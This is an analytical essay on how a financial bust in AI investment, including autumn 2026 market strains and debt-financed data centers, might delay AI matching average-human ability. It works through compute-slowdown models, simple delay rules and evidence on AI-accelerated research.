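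Some of the borrowing does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that such arrangements add debt and hide risks while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is an example. Meta owns 20% of the venture and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). A separate company called Beignet borrowed roughly $27 billion for the project, about 90% of its value. The project has $1.12 of cash available for every dollar due to lenders, so an 11% fall in that cash would leave too little to pay them. Meta can end its leases every four years, but it has to pay if the buildings then sell for less than an agreed floor.

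Specialized data-center firms, often called neoclouds, have fewer financial resources to draw on. The best known, CoreWeave, borrows to buy chips and rents them out. About two thirds of its revenue in 2025 came from Microsoft. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it, so the company will need new or renewed contracts to repay the last part of the loan.

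The independent labs depend most on outside money. In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for those plans. A company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when these chips sell, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Other companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centers, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

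Anthropic therefore didn't need $50 billion of its own, but lenders had to believe that it would keep earning for years. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that "circular financing", in which money circulates among AI firms, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

### How a slump reaches the chips

A recession would hurt AI investment partly by reducing profits from businesses that have little to do with AI. Alphabet earns most of its money from search advertising, and Amazon sells groceries and other consumer goods as well as cloud computing. Their free cash flow is already negative, so they would have to borrow to replace each lost dollar of profit or cut their spending. This happened on a small scale in the third quarter, when Amazon's retail revenue was weak in a year when it nearly doubled its AI spending. According to *Wall Street jitters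 deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026), the economist Christopher Low concluded that Amazon would need more debt.

Even Microsoft has little cash to spare. Its operations generated almost $183 billion of cash in its latest fiscal year, and it plans to spend about $170 billion in 2026. The two periods don't match exactly, but on these figures a 7% fall in operating cash would use up the surplus. Labs would also have less money for their leases if companies canceled their AI subscriptions.

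Higher interest rates reduce the number of chips a firm can buy, but only modestly. The yield on one CoreWeave bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in October. A firm that can spend $1 billion a year repaying five-year loans can buy $3.8 billion of chips at 10% interest and $3.4 billion at 15%, a drop of 12%. The drop is this small because most of the money goes toward repaying principal. Chip purchases would fall much further if lenders refused to lend, and lenders who demand 15% may be close to refusing.

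Falling share prices can cut off money for young companies that planned to sell shares, while for hyperscalers they change the incentives. In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria said that if AI progress slowed, hyperscalers could stop building data centers and "digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, so their cash flow would jump. Luria compared this to Amazon cutting back on warehouse building after the pandemic. A hyperscaler could therefore cut its chip orders sharply without being in financial trouble, and its shareholders might be pleased.

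Investors can lose confidence in several deals at once, even when the deals look separate. After the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, the companies that had borrowed for Meta's Hyperion and El Paso data centers got one too. Schmedders argues that losses can spread even if no large customer defaults. If a hyperscaler only reduces its plans, investors may mark down shares, bonds and private loans at the same time, and then hesitate to fund the next project.

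### The strains of autumn 2026

The autumn's first scare began on Saturday, September 12, when Dario Amodei called for stronger safety measures and even a slowdown in model development, and Sam Altman backed him. On Monday morning Nvidia's shares fell more than 3%, and an index of chip companies fell almost 6%. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, which fits Luria's argument that hyperscalers could gain from building less. Investors had other worries too. Oil was above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and they increasingly expected another interest rate rise.

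In October the trouble moved to debt markets, where investors were buying insurance against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle, according to DiMauro (2026) in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes *The Economist*'s calculation that the price of this insurance implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to service its debts within five years. That is about 17% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because buyers of insurance usually pay more than their expected loss.

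The Australian data-center company Firmus also pulled back from selling shares to the public. In *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, Mathis (2026) considered a milder explanation, that investors were just becoming choosier about which AI companies to fund. Credit markets gave this view some support. At the end of November, Brill reported that financially strong US companies in general were still paying less than one percentage point more than the government to borrow.

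The worst days came at the end of October, when the hyperscalers reported their results. Alphabet fell 12% on October 29, its worst day since it went public in 2004. The next day, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. Fear about AI spending was only part of the reason. Intel, which fell by as much as 30%, blamed a weak PC market and manufacturing bottlenecks, and Alphabet's search advertising had weakened. The AI boom had itself contributed to the weak PC market by making memory chips scarce and PCs more expensive.

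On November 8, the economist Paul Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that hyperscalers' shares were down 27% from their peak. He left open whether AI was a bubble, but argued that if it was, its bursting would "almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than after the 1990s technology boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. Schmedders estimates that companies supplying the AI boom lost a total of $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. AI shares rallied at the end of November.

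Krugman's argument reverses the usual picture, in which a recession begins elsewhere and then hits AI. It is plausible because AI investment now supports the rest of the economy, which would weaken if that investment fell. *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, 2026) said in January that AI investment accounted for a substantial share of economic growth. In July the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that rapid growth in AI investment was cushioning the world economy against the energy shock from war in the Middle East (Asoodani, 2026, *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*).

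However, spending forecasts did not fall with share prices. The forecasts below come from Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026), Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion on AI* (2026).

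| Forecaster | When made | Companies covered | Spending by or in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Ratings | August | Six US companies, including SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | September | Five US hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion |
| TrendForce | October | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | November | Eight companies | About $1.6 trillion |

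The totals cover different companies, so they don't show a rising trend. It is more telling that in mid-October TrendForce, a market research firm, raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, and that Morgan Stanley kept its figure in November. By early December, share prices had fallen sharply over the autumn and weak borrowers had run into trouble, but AI spending had not fallen, so this was not yet an investment bust.

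Higher spending does not always mean more compute. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to more expensive components. Whether companies can keep spending this much depends on future revenue, and estimates of the revenue they need vary widely. Goldman Sachs estimates that the five US hyperscalers would break even with about $300 billion of AI revenue a year. The research firm Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-center owners need for a decent return, or about $1 trillion a year. Gartner's estimate covers more owners and uses a stricter standard than breaking even.

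### What central banks expect from a bust

In August, five ECB economists writing in a personal capacity argued in *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) that share prices would probably fall even if AI succeeds. They start by assuming that investors are rational. When a technology is new, investors bet little on it and might gain a great deal, so a high share price makes sense. Its failure would barely affect investors who own many other things. Once the whole economy has adopted it, a failure would hurt everything they own, so they demand a higher return for the risk. This lowers share prices, unless profits grow fast enough to make up for it. If investors were also overconfident, prices can fall further.

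In the rational version, prices fall because AI has spread so widely. Such a fall would be a reason to expect AI that matches the average human later only because labs would have less money for compute.

Andersson and colleagues drew only stylized paths for share prices and did not estimate the damage to output. They explained that a fall in prices could lead investors to withdraw money from funds, which would then sell shares to repay them and push prices down further. They also warned that policymakers have much less room to cut interest rates or increase public spending than they had after the dot-com crash.

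In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), the IMF describes a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4%. It warns of far-reaching consequences if technology investment falls more sharply. Krugman's forecast is much gloomier, but the two are compatible because he was describing a burst bubble and the IMF a moderate correction.

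Central banks' other warnings are about where losses would spread. In July the Bank of England said that if AI shares fell, stock markets could have a "sharp" correction, especially in the US, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. In May the ECB warned that private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, could become a bigger risk to euro-area institutions if AI earns less than expected, The Asia Business Daily reported. In November it warned that a "shift in the AI narrative" could cause an abrupt fall in prices, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

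One possible trigger is competition that makes AI cheap and plentiful but loses investors money. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB's November review mentions competition from cheaper AI models. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) says that intense competition could shrink AI companies' profits and set off a correction even if AI makes the economy more productive.

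### Why compute would keep growing for a while

A reader of Todd's post on AI stocks argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed its underlying technology, because AI progress depends on rapid growth in compute and staff, which both depend on investment. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought that share prices could crash without investment falling much, since hyperscalers' revenue doesn't vary much with the economy. He added that a lot of compute growth was already on the way because of past investment, so the effect of spending cuts might not appear for a couple of years. By then, new advances might have attracted more money.

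The second point changed the reader's mind. Todd was less sure of the first than when he wrote the post, because hyperscalers now spend much more relative to their revenue and debt pays for more of the compute. The autumn's events support his doubt.

TrendForce's figures show the delay. The nine companies it covers spent about $465 billion in 2025 and will spend $957 billion in 2026, a total of $1.42 trillion. The table uses this total as a rough measure of the equipment they own. This measure doesn't account for older equipment, chips wearing out or price changes, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI.

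| Spending in 2027 | Total since the start of 2025 | Growth during 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.53 trillion, as forecast | $2.95 trillion | 108% |
| $957 billion, the same as in 2026 | $2.38 trillion | 67% |
| $479 billion, half as much | $1.90 trillion | 34% |
| Nothing | $1.42 trillion | 0% |

If spending halved in 2027, the companies would still end the year with a third more equipment than they started with. That would be about 36% less than forecast, and the gap would grow each year that spending stayed low. So a short downturn would leave them much closer to the forecast than a long one.

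Companies also can't quickly halve their spending, because they have signed contracts. Anthropic's lenders are paying out their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and Epoch AI expects around $24 billion to have been paid out by summer 2027. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading labs. That conclusion predates the autumn, so it is better evidence about compute already on order than about what lenders would agree to today.

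Profitable parent companies could also soften a bust. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects them to spend $1.2 trillion that year. If both forecasts cover roughly the same companies, the hyperscalers could avoid new borrowing by cutting about a sixth of their planned spending. They would still spend about $1 trillion, well above their 2026 level, so a closed credit market alone would not make their spending shrink.

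This calculation is too optimistic for a slump because it leaves out dividends, old debts that come due and borrowing through separate companies such as Beignet. It also relies on earnings growing about 30% a year, and some of those earnings come from renting compute to labs that depend on outside investors. But it suggests that labs inside rich companies, such as Google DeepMind, are better protected than Anthropic or OpenAI.

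Bankruptcies could also make compute cheaper. If a neocloud went bankrupt, its chips would still work, and lenders would want to sell them or rent them out quickly. Labs that still had money could then buy more compute per dollar. The benefit would be temporary because newer chips soon outperform old ones. Half-built data centers might also never be finished.

Suppliers' guarantees would help in a small bust but might fail in a large one. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032, but it would owe the most just when its own chip sales were falling.

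Governments could step in too, especially if they saw AI as vital to national security, but replacing the lost investment would be very expensive. The five companies plan to spend $828 billion in 2026, not far below the roughly $1 trillion the US is spending on defense this fiscal year. Governments would also face high borrowing costs, since the ECB says yields on long-term government bonds are at their highest in two decades. Keeping one or two labs running would be much cheaper than rescuing the whole industry.

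Chinese companies might keep building while American ones cut back. The weekend before chip shares fell in September, the Chinese lab Z.AI raised another $5 billion. That is only 0.6% of what the five American companies plan to spend in 2026, so Chinese labs could not make up for a large fall in American spending. But the capability date depends on the first lab to match the average human, and a bust in the US would not stop every lab.

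### Shortages of chips or power

A war over Taiwan would reduce compute by cutting off most of the supply of advanced chips, however much money the labs had. A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues, so other countries could not replace the lost production quickly. The last row of the table above, which assumes no new equipment, is close to the worst case but somewhat too severe, because factories elsewhere would keep working. A dispute over rare earths, which the IMF lists as a source of trade friction, could interrupt supplies without a war.

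The price of existing chips would distinguish a war from a bust. In a bust, owners would sell chips cheaply because too few customers wanted them. In a war, chips would become very expensive, and anyone who already owned a data center would be in a strong position.

A leading lab might still be able to expand by taking chips from other users. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-center AI chips at any time. With no new chips, a company with 10% could increase its compute at most tenfold by buying all the rest, and one with 40% at most 2.5-fold. Much smaller purchases might be enough for one very large training run, but they would leave less compute for everyone else. A war could therefore delay the deployment date sooner than the capability date.

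An energy shortage could reduce compute faster than a war or a bust, because it can shut down chips that are already running. High energy prices are much less of a threat. One gigawatt of computing uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs around $700 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. The chips for Anthropic's deal need a little over a gigawatt and cost about $34.5 billion, or $6.9 billion a year over five years. If the price of electricity doubled, the extra cost would be about a tenth of the annual cost of the chips.

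Expensive energy can still do damage by raising inflation and interest rates, as investors feared in September. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warned that the conflict in the Middle East could add to doubts about returns on AI, because making the components and running the data centers take a lot of energy. As of July, the conflict had raised energy prices, but data centers still had enough power and AI investment was still accelerating.

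## From slower compute growth to a later date

How much a loss of compute would delay AI depends on how closely AI's abilities follow compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can finish at a stated success rate, if labs could not keep adding compute as fast as they did up to 2025. The calculation does not depend on why compute growth slows, so it applies to a bust as well as to a shortage of chips or power.

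### The model

The first assumption is that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is a function whose shape is unspecified for now. A new method that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles A, which has the same effect on Y as doubling C.

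The second assumption is that labs improve their algorithms by running experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and E is experimental compute, the computing labs use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists use the same equation for invention in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of E. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out because they think it plausible that labs have a greater shortage of compute than of people to design experiments.

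Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value within months, and from then on

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g stands for a growth rate. If labs stopped adding experimental compute, the bottom of the ratio would keep rising while the top stood still, and algorithmic progress would gradually fade. A long halt in compute growth therefore does damage twice, since training runs stop getting bigger and better methods also arrive more slowly.

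The time horizon grows at the combined rate of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by γ, which measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, the horizon's growth halves too. This holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which would have been an odd coincidence if γ had been changing.

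They put γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. So multiplying training compute by ten without changing the algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. When algorithms improve too, the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute.

Leaving out researchers makes little difference. In a slump, labs would probably hire more slowly as well as buy fewer chips, and if staff and compute growth slowed equally, the result would be the same. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while its compute growth halved, growth in the horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

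### The test on Llama and Qwen

Outsiders can check the model by plotting time horizon against training compute, with both scales logarithmic, for AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The points should fall on a straight line, and the slope should be the same for every such family of models, however good its algorithms are.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. The resulting 30 data points covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope fitted all of them fairly well, accounting for about 91% of the variation left after allowing for each family's different starting level on each benchmark (R-squared of 0.906).

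The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size differed between versions. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by counting only the compute that a model with the ideal ratio would have needed for the same result, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

They call the test consistent with their theory but not decisive. That is about right, since it covers only two model families, both much smaller than today's leading models, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R-squared of 0.972. If the curve is right, the main results understate the delays.

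### OpenAI's own plans as a slowdown

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025. They assumed that the processing chips provide per dollar would keep growing at its past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
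|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |

All of these delays occur without a bust. OpenAI expected its spending to rise every year, but its compute to grow at a slower rate than before. The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. A lab that needs high reliability on month-long tasks has to make most of the remaining progress after compute growth slows.

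The model's forecast dates are already outdated. By November 2026, leading AI models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A work month is about four times as long, or two more doublings. At the present rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027, about two years before the date the model gave with no slowdown. So the model is now more useful for estimating the effect of a change in compute than for predicting when AI will reach a given horizon.

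### Three rules for estimating a delay

If progress is proportional to compute growth, then when that growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, each calendar year brings only f years' worth of the old progress. Halving the growth rate here means that compute takes twice as long to double. Fivefold annual growth would become about 2.2-fold, because growing 2.2-fold a year for two years multiplies compute by about five.

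The first rule is for a temporary slowdown. If growth runs at a fraction f for L years and then returns to its old rate,

delay = (1 − f) × L

Two years of compute growth at half the usual rate delay the date by one year, as does one year with no growth. Under this rule, a slump can't delay the date by more than its own length, because existing compute keeps working and labs can resume from where they stopped.

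The earlier scenarios for AI spending in 2027 use TrendForce's figures as a rough measure of compute. The rule gives these delays for those scenarios.

| Spending in 2027 | Growth during 2027 | Fraction of forecast growth rate (f) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 108% | 1 | None |
| Same as in 2026 | 67% | 0.71 | 3.5 months |
| Half of 2026 | 34% | 0.40 | 7 months |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 12 months |

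A year of halved AI spending would look like a disaster on the stock market but would delay AI by only about seven months. Three such years would delay it by about two years, compared with growth that stayed at the 2027 rate. The delay is more than three times as long because the same amount of new equipment adds a smaller percentage to the total each year.

The second rule is for growth that never recovers. If AI would have arrived in R years and growth falls to a fraction f after s years,

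years until AI arrives = s + (R − s) / f

Suppose AI would match the average human in six years if compute kept growing at its current rate. If that growth rate halves permanently after two years, the remaining four years of progress will take eight, and AI will match the average human after 10 years instead of six.

The third rule is for a one-time loss, such as a wave of bankruptcies or a cut-off of supplies, followed by growth at a steady rate. If compute falls to 1/k of its planned level and then grows by a factor G each year,

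delay = ln k / ln G

The delay is the time compute takes to reach the level that labs would otherwise have had. If compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold shortfall causes a delay of ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. If it grows twofold a year, the delay is 19 months. The delay may be shorter at first, because a lab that loses chips keeps the algorithms it has already found.

The next table gives the results of all three rules for compute shocks that start in January 2028. November 2030 is the Metaculus median from mid-2026, and the other two dates are examples.

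| Date without the shock | Growth halves for two years | Growth halves for good | Compute falls to a third, then grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| November 2030 | November 2031 | September 2033 | July 2031 |
| January 2035 | January 2036 | January 2042 | September 2035 |

The delay depends more on how long a slump lasts and how far away the threshold is when it starts than on how severe the crash is. A crash that wipes out two thirds of planned compute but ends in a quick recovery delays the date by eight months. A lasting 30% fall in the growth rate delays it by more than two and a half years if the threshold was six years away.

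The second rule can give too late a date if the forecast already assumes a slowdown. The LEAP panel's median of about 2057 can't depend on compute growing at its current rate for three more decades, since nobody could pay for that. Doubling the panel's remaining 30 years would count the same slowdown twice.

All three rules also leave out the time it takes to turn chips into a finished model and the choices a lab has when compute is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. With that split, a lab could double the compute for its final training runs by cutting the compute for experiments by a ninth. Its next model would be better than the rules suggest, but later ones would be weaker because the lab would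 have found fewer improvements.

### The window before 2030

Many people who expect AGI soon also think that compute growth must slow around 2030 even without a slump. Training compute for leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, mostly because companies spent more, and they can't keep raising their spending at that rate. In a debate, Kokotajlo put the largest training run of 2020 at around $3–5 million and said spending had risen by about two and a half orders of magnitude in the five years since. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford.

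The growth in industry-wide spending would also be hard to sustain. TrendForce's forecast of $1.53 trillion for 2027 assumes 60% growth. Three more years at that rate would bring annual spending to $6.3 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of US annual economic output. Electricity and chip supplies are limited too. Training runs much larger than those expected for 2030 could need over 40% of US electricity and a larger number of advanced chips than Taiwan's TSMC can realistically make.

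Whitfill and colleagues also cite Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI, who argue that longer lead times will slow compute growth. A larger data center takes longer to plan and build, so its owner has to commit money further in advance, with less idea of what AI will be worth when the building opens.

If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, historically about 35% a year. Compute now grows 4.5-fold a year, so f = ln 1.35 / ln 4.5, or about 0.2. Each year after the slowdown would then produce roughly a fifth as much progress as a year does today. Forecasters who accept this argument put much of their probability of AI matching the average human on the next few years and spread the rest over the following decades.

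A bust before 2030 would therefore affect the years in which AI is most likely to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is three and a half years away at the start of 2027, and fast compute growth lasts until the end of 2030. Without a bust, AI reaches the threshold in mid-2030. If compute stops growing for one year, half a year's worth of progress remains at the end of 2030. Progress then slows to a fifth of its old speed, so the remainder takes two and a half years, and AI reaches the threshold in mid-2033. The delay is three years, compared with one year if fast growth had continued after 2030.

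That example assumes that fast growth ends on a fixed date, which is probably too pessimistic. Fast growth would end mostly because of limits on total spending, power and manufacturing, and a bust would leave the industry further below those limits. The industry could then grow quickly for an extra year, in which case AI would arrive in mid-2031. The three-year delay becomes more plausible if investors who lost money in the bust refuse to finance growth at the old pace.

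The window argument was also made when few people expected AI to contribute much to its own development before 2030. If AI does, compute may no longer determine how fast it improves.

### Whether AI can make up for missing compute

The strongest reason to doubt the three rules is that Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Their model applies only until something like that begins, and events since they wrote suggest that compute is not the only thing that determines how fast AI improves.

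The time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every 3.6, so its growth rate has almost doubled. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute that used to grow 4.5-fold a year would now have to grow about 19-fold. The world's stock of AI chips grows only 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. New training methods may explain part of the mismatch, as may the differences between METR's newer and older tasks. Research done by AI itself is an obvious candidate for the rest.

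OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, compared with 23% in March. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would take. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users.

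METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence on how much this speeds up overall progress. Its figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as they otherwise would, or 1.24 times on a cautious reading.

A rough calculation shows whether that would be enough. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, about half of normal progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. If compute growth halved, larger training runs would contribute only a quarter of normal progress, so algorithms would have to improve 1.5 times as fast to maintain the overall pace. If compute growth stopped, they would have to improve twice as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7, with compute growth unchanged, means that the contribution from algorithms has grown from 0.5 to 1.2 times the normal rate of total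 progress. The next table assumes that a slump would not reduce AI's contribution.

| AI's speed-up | Pace with normal compute growth | Pace with half the growth | Pace with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.24x | 1.24 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 1.7x | 1.7 | 1.45 | 1.2 |

On METR's central figures, AI would improve faster even with no compute growth than it did before agents began to help. Dates forecast from today's trend would still move later, because progress would be about 30% slower (1.2 instead of 1.7). But calculating the effect of a bust from the old trend would greatly overestimate the delay.

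The weak point is the assumption that AI's contribution would continue. Even the first row is too optimistic for a long slump, since in the original model algorithmic progress also slows when experimental compute stops growing. An agent may write the code for an experiment in ten minutes, but running the experiment and the agent still takes chips. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and its heaviest users up to $23,000. In a slump, a lab would have to divide fewer chips between training, experiments, paying customers and these agents.

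*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up one of METR's conclusions as "no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns" that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself.) This supports the view that the speed-up would last, but METR studied a company whose compute was growing rapidly, where a compute bottleneck would be hardest to see. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, recent progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone.

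### Getting more from each experiment

If AI became better at choosing experiments, labs would need to run fewer of them, which would directly ease a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing text for training a language model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts tried the problems under the same limits and with the same coding AI.

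The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a problem needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result and the AI needs 10, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If that rate applied to real research, a lab whose experimental compute fell to a third of its planned level could make up the loss in less than five months, because a threefold gain is 1.6 doublings. The third rule gives eight months. But the comparison favors AI, because the multiplier measures time saved on the same chip, and a lab with a third of its chips would have to run in sequence the experiments it used to run in parallel.

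Several other findings in Jaffe and Sherburn's paper suggest that the benefit would be smaller in practice:

- Every problem came with a quick and accurate way to score an answer. When they hid the scoring from two models on half of the problems, the multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their former values, though the sample was too small to be sure of the size of the drop.
- The quality of the AI's final answers, regardless of how much compute it used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.
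- None of the 540 final answers they classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts did not invent anything either.
- Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and seldom repeated an experiment to check.

So the models mostly got better at finding good combinations of known methods. That skill could keep a lab progressing through a slump of a year or two, but if the known methods began to run out, the lab would need new ideas and probably large experiments to test them.

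### Whether progress could sustain itself without more compute

Compute would matter much less if AI research reached what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if labs add no people or chips. They estimate that this requires each extra point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Below 15%, progress without new compute would continue but gradually slow. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues thought this gain was rising when they published in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

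Cunningham and colleagues did not count the benefit of better-chosen experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found that a lab with no human researchers would pass the threshold under most of the original assumptions. But if a third of research spending still goes to people, and experiments take more than about 30%, the lab does not pass under any of them. Older estimates put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, and experiments at most of the compute. A lab with that budget would not pass the threshold, so a bust in the near future would probably still slow AI down, though one that came after labs had automated most of their research might not.

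Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on growing compute. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues review, better algorithms for the first stage of training cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some improvements evidently pay off only in very large training runs. If runs stopped growing, labs would gain less from the methods they discovered.

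A slump could delay the capability date for average-human AI even if it did not delay coding milestones. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Research agents get quick feedback because it is easy to test whether a program runs faster. Remembering what a colleague said last week, or understanding what is happening in a kitchen, is harder to score automatically. During a slump, AI could keep getting better at writing its own training code while improving much more slowly at these everyday abilities, which an average adult has and AI still partly lacks.

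A bust would also break the loop in which AI revenue pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop but leave it out of the 15% threshold, partly because it works more slowly than the research loop.

### How long forecasters expect the delay to be

Few of the people who discuss how long a bust would delay AI have published a number. Some expect a financial crisis to have at most a modest effect on when AI becomes dangerously capable. Others think a recession that cuts funding for speculative research is quite likely, and more likely than most people in AI assume, but would not delay AGI by much.

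The best argument for a modest delay is that some companies would survive a bust. Google has other income, and it could hire researchers from bankrupt rivals and take over nearly finished data centers. In one version of the argument, a leading company with $40–80 billion a year in revenue could still afford 2–4 gigawatts of computing for training by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together had already passed that revenue by July 2026. The largest models of 2031 might then have about a third of the compute they would have had if the boom had continued.

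When compute is growing fivefold a year, a threefold shortfall causes a delay of eight months. Under the same argument, however, compute growth slows by around 2030 to roughly the rate at which chips improve. If that rate is 35% a year, the same shortfall causes a delay of ln 3 / ln 1.35, or 3.7 years. People who agree on how much compute a bust would destroy can therefore still disagree by three years about the delay.

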